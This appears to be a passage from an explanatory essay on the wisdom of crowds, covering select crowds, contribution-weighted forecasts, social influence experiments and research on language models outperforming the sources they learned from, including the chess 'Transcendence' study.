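A compromise is to use past performance only to decide who gets in, and then to count everyone admitted equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, call such a group a select crowd. They tested the idea with simulations and 90 existing datasets, and found that averaging five knowledgeable judges was accurate across a wide range of settings. One of their sources was a survey in which professional economists forecast economic indicators for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, according to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*

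The variance formula suggests why five judges can be enough. If all the judges are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, one judge has a variance of 1, the average of five has 0.44 and the average of thirty has 0.32. Five judges therefore provide more than four-fifths of the improvement that thirty would. If the judges aren't equally good, the twenty-five the developer leaves out are also likely to be worse than the five it keeps.

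Choosing a select crowd requires less precise track records than picking the single best judge or weighting each judge exactly. One lucky test result can lead a developer to pick the wrong single judge, but a select crowd of five still has four good members if one got in by luck. The developer also needs only a rough ranking of the judges, not exact weights.

Soll told Duke Fuqua that he had in mind cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to choose from. A developer with six annotators has little choice, and any developer needs a record of annotators' accuracy to choose among them. How that record is collected may not matter much. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets, in which people bet on events, with polls that ask for forecasts, and found them equally good at identifying elite forecasters. The paper also recommends small, select crowds.

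### Weighting by contribution to the group

The five most accurate judges may all know the same things. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) instead measure each person's contribution by how much worse the group would have done without them.

They score the group's average forecast on every event from 0 to 100. For an event that happened, the score is

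100 − 100 × (1 − average probability)²

so answering 50% to everything earns 75. A judge's *contribution* is the group's score with that judge minus its score without them, averaged over the events the judge forecast. Judges with a negative contribution get no weight in later forecasts, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose Nadia and four colleagues forecast two events, both of which happen. On the first, all five answer 90%. Removing any one of them wouldn't change the group's average, so each contributes 0 points. On the second, Nadia answers 70% and the others each answer 20%. The group's average is 30%, which scores 51. Without Nadia it would have been 20%, which scores 36, so she contributed 15 points. Without one of her colleagues, the group would have scored about 54, so each colleague contributed about −3 points.

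Nadia would therefore get all the weight on the next event. If the developer had weighted the five by their own average scores (95 for Nadia and 67.5 for each of the others), she would have got 26%. Average scores are closer together because everyone does well on easy events, while contributions depend on the events where people differed.

The measure also accounts for some duplication. If a sixth person had given the same forecasts as Nadia, each would have contributed about 9 points instead of 15, because removing one would still have left the other.

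Budescu and Chen tested this on volunteers who had forecast current events on a public website. The main comparison used the 420 volunteers, out of 1,233, who had forecast at least ten events. Weighting by contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. It also beat both on professional forecasts of two economic indicators that the European Central Bank had collected over 53 quarters, where it could also identify a smaller group of top contributors. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. According to Chen's slides, *Contribution weighted model*, the method works best when the crowd contains real expertise, from training or working in teams.

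In the example, though, Nadia ended up determining the whole forecast because of one event. She may have known something the others didn't, or she may usually disagree with everybody and have happened to be right this time. Ten events give little evidence of which is true. Budescu and Chen also cite a warning from Soll and Larrick that weights based on past performance tend to concentrate on a few people, which is risky when future questions differ from past ones.

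Still, for a developer who has questions with known answers, this is probably the most useful of these methods for finding the specialist whom nine laypeople outvoted. Her measured contribution comes from the questions where the laypeople share a misconception.

### What copying does to a pool

Suppose ten websites estimate the same quantity, each with a variance of 4. If the estimates are independent, their average has a variance of 0.4. If nine of the sites copy one page and the tenth does its own work, the average has a variance of 3.28, only slightly better than a single page. Counting the nine copies as one source would lower the variance to 2, because the developer would then give equal weight to the only two independent estimates it has.

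People rarely copy as completely as websites do. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a milder kind of influence on 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accurate estimates. For two questions they saw no one else's estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every estimate.

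Before group members influenced one another, their pooled estimates were accurate only if the researchers used the right kind of average. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 838, because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, in which a guess ten times too high balances one ten times too low, was 174.

When students saw one another's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's pooled answer didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Working outwards from the middle estimate, an observer would have had to include about one more person on each side to capture the truth than in groups whose members didn't see one another's estimates.

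Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate, and earned more, so their confidence made sense. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals improved but argued that this was compatible with harm to the group. They pointed to an identity:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

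Errors here are squared, and diversity is the variance of the estimates around their average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the group's error is 25. The average individual error is 650 and diversity is 625. After seeing each other's guesses, the two people revise their own to 100 and 110. The average individual error falls to 50 and diversity falls to 25, but the group's error is still 25.

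Both sides are right about this example. After the two people talk, someone who planned to ask only one of them is much better off, but someone who planned to average their guesses gains nothing. That person may also be misled, because two guesses ten apart look far more trustworthy than guesses fifty apart. The experiment shows that agreement becomes a poor guide to accuracy once people have seen one another's answers, which matters a great deal to a developer that estimates reliability from agreement. It doesn't show that influence makes a pooled answer worse, since the groups' error fell slightly.

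Later experiments have had mixed results on whether social influence improves group estimates. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that it reliably improved them in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anybody else. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people, found that social influence sometimes led to herding and worse estimates.

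Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the result depended on how the first estimates were distributed. When a few people made extremely high first guesses, as in Zurich, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. More equal influence worked better when the first guesses were closer to a bell curve.

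The explanation makes sense, because a few absurd guesses can ruin an ordinary average, and giving extra influence to one person picked at random will usually bring the average closer to a reasonable value. A developer could probably get much of that benefit from the median or the geometric mean, without letting its sources influence one another.

### Whether a model can beat everyone it learned from

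A language model also pools its sources, though nobody collects and averages their answers. It learns how likely each continuation is across all the text it has seen. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model that imitates mediocre sources can do better than every one of them.

Researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, and it learned to predict the next character in the record. They did not give it the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

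The result depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among options. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it predicted. At lower temperatures, it favours the most likely option more strongly. The usual formula raises each probability to the power of 1 / temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, it will play the first move 46% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 79% of the time at 0.1, and practically always at 0.001.

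At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model's improvement over its training players is large, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain comes from something like a vote. Suppose that in some position each weak player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different blunders, 10% of the time each. A model that imitates them perfectly will also give the best move a 40% chance. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat its best source at this temperature if all sources contribute equally to every position. At a very low temperature, the model plays the best move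 every time, because that move has more votes than any single blunder, even without a majority.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the queen. If different players make such mistakes in different positions, a model that plays the most common move will avoid most of them.

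Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. In positions that many games share, moves were indeed less varied among players rated up to 1500 than among those rated up to 1000. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions, which seldom occur twice. A simpler explanation may be that a model of this size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board. In that case, the two weaker datasets would produce large gains and the strongest would produce none, however varied the mistakes were.

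### Learning from specialists

Voting helps when every source has some idea of the answer, but on most subjects, most people have none. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They tested these and voting with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about invented people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the facts earlier.

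In the test of voting, the team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text by 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

Abreu and colleagues call the second way *skill selection*. Each expert knew some subjects much better than others, and the team varied how far experts kept to what they knew. The probability that an expert wrote down a given fact was

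α × (the expert's accuracy on that subject) + (1 − α)

When α is 0, experts write about everything equally. When α is 1, someone who is right 90% of the time about law and 10% of the time about medicine writes nine legal facts for every medical one. At 0.8, the ratio falls to about three to one. With enough experts and a high enough α, the models got nearly everything right, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Nobody told the models who was an expert in what, but the experts wrote most of the text on their own subjects, so they had the most influence on what the models learned about those subjects.

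In the third way, *skill generalisation*, the model answers questions that none of its sources could. One source might know which company makes a drug, and another where that company is based. A model could combine the two to say which city the drug's maker is based in. This was much harder, and a larger model that recalled nearly all the separate facts answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that guesses from how often words occur together. Varying the wording of the training text raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, though naming the company first splits the problem into two questions, each of which some source could answer.

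These experiments show what is possible when researchers build the right conditions into the data. In the voting test, the experts' errors were independent because a computer chose the errors at random. On the web, people read one another and can repeat each other's errors, and copies of a page are counted as extra votes.

When sources share an error, voting makes things worse. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer a question say that antibiotics cure flu. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 will be wrong 60% of the time. At a very low temperature it will be wrong every time, which makes it less accurate than a page picked at random. Zhang and colleagues are careful to claim only that their method removes errors, and they give no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

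Skill selection can produce the right answer if the people who know it write more. If nine laypeople each write one page claiming that antibiotics cure flu and a pharmacist writes ten pages explaining that they don't, the correct pages outnumber the false ones by ten to nine. But how much people write about a subject often depends on their free time, their advertising income or their wish to persuade. The Pravda network, which publishes millions of articles a year, could produce far more pages than the experts on a subject. If a model learns from whoever writes most, its developer has to decide whose pages to include and how often to repeat them.
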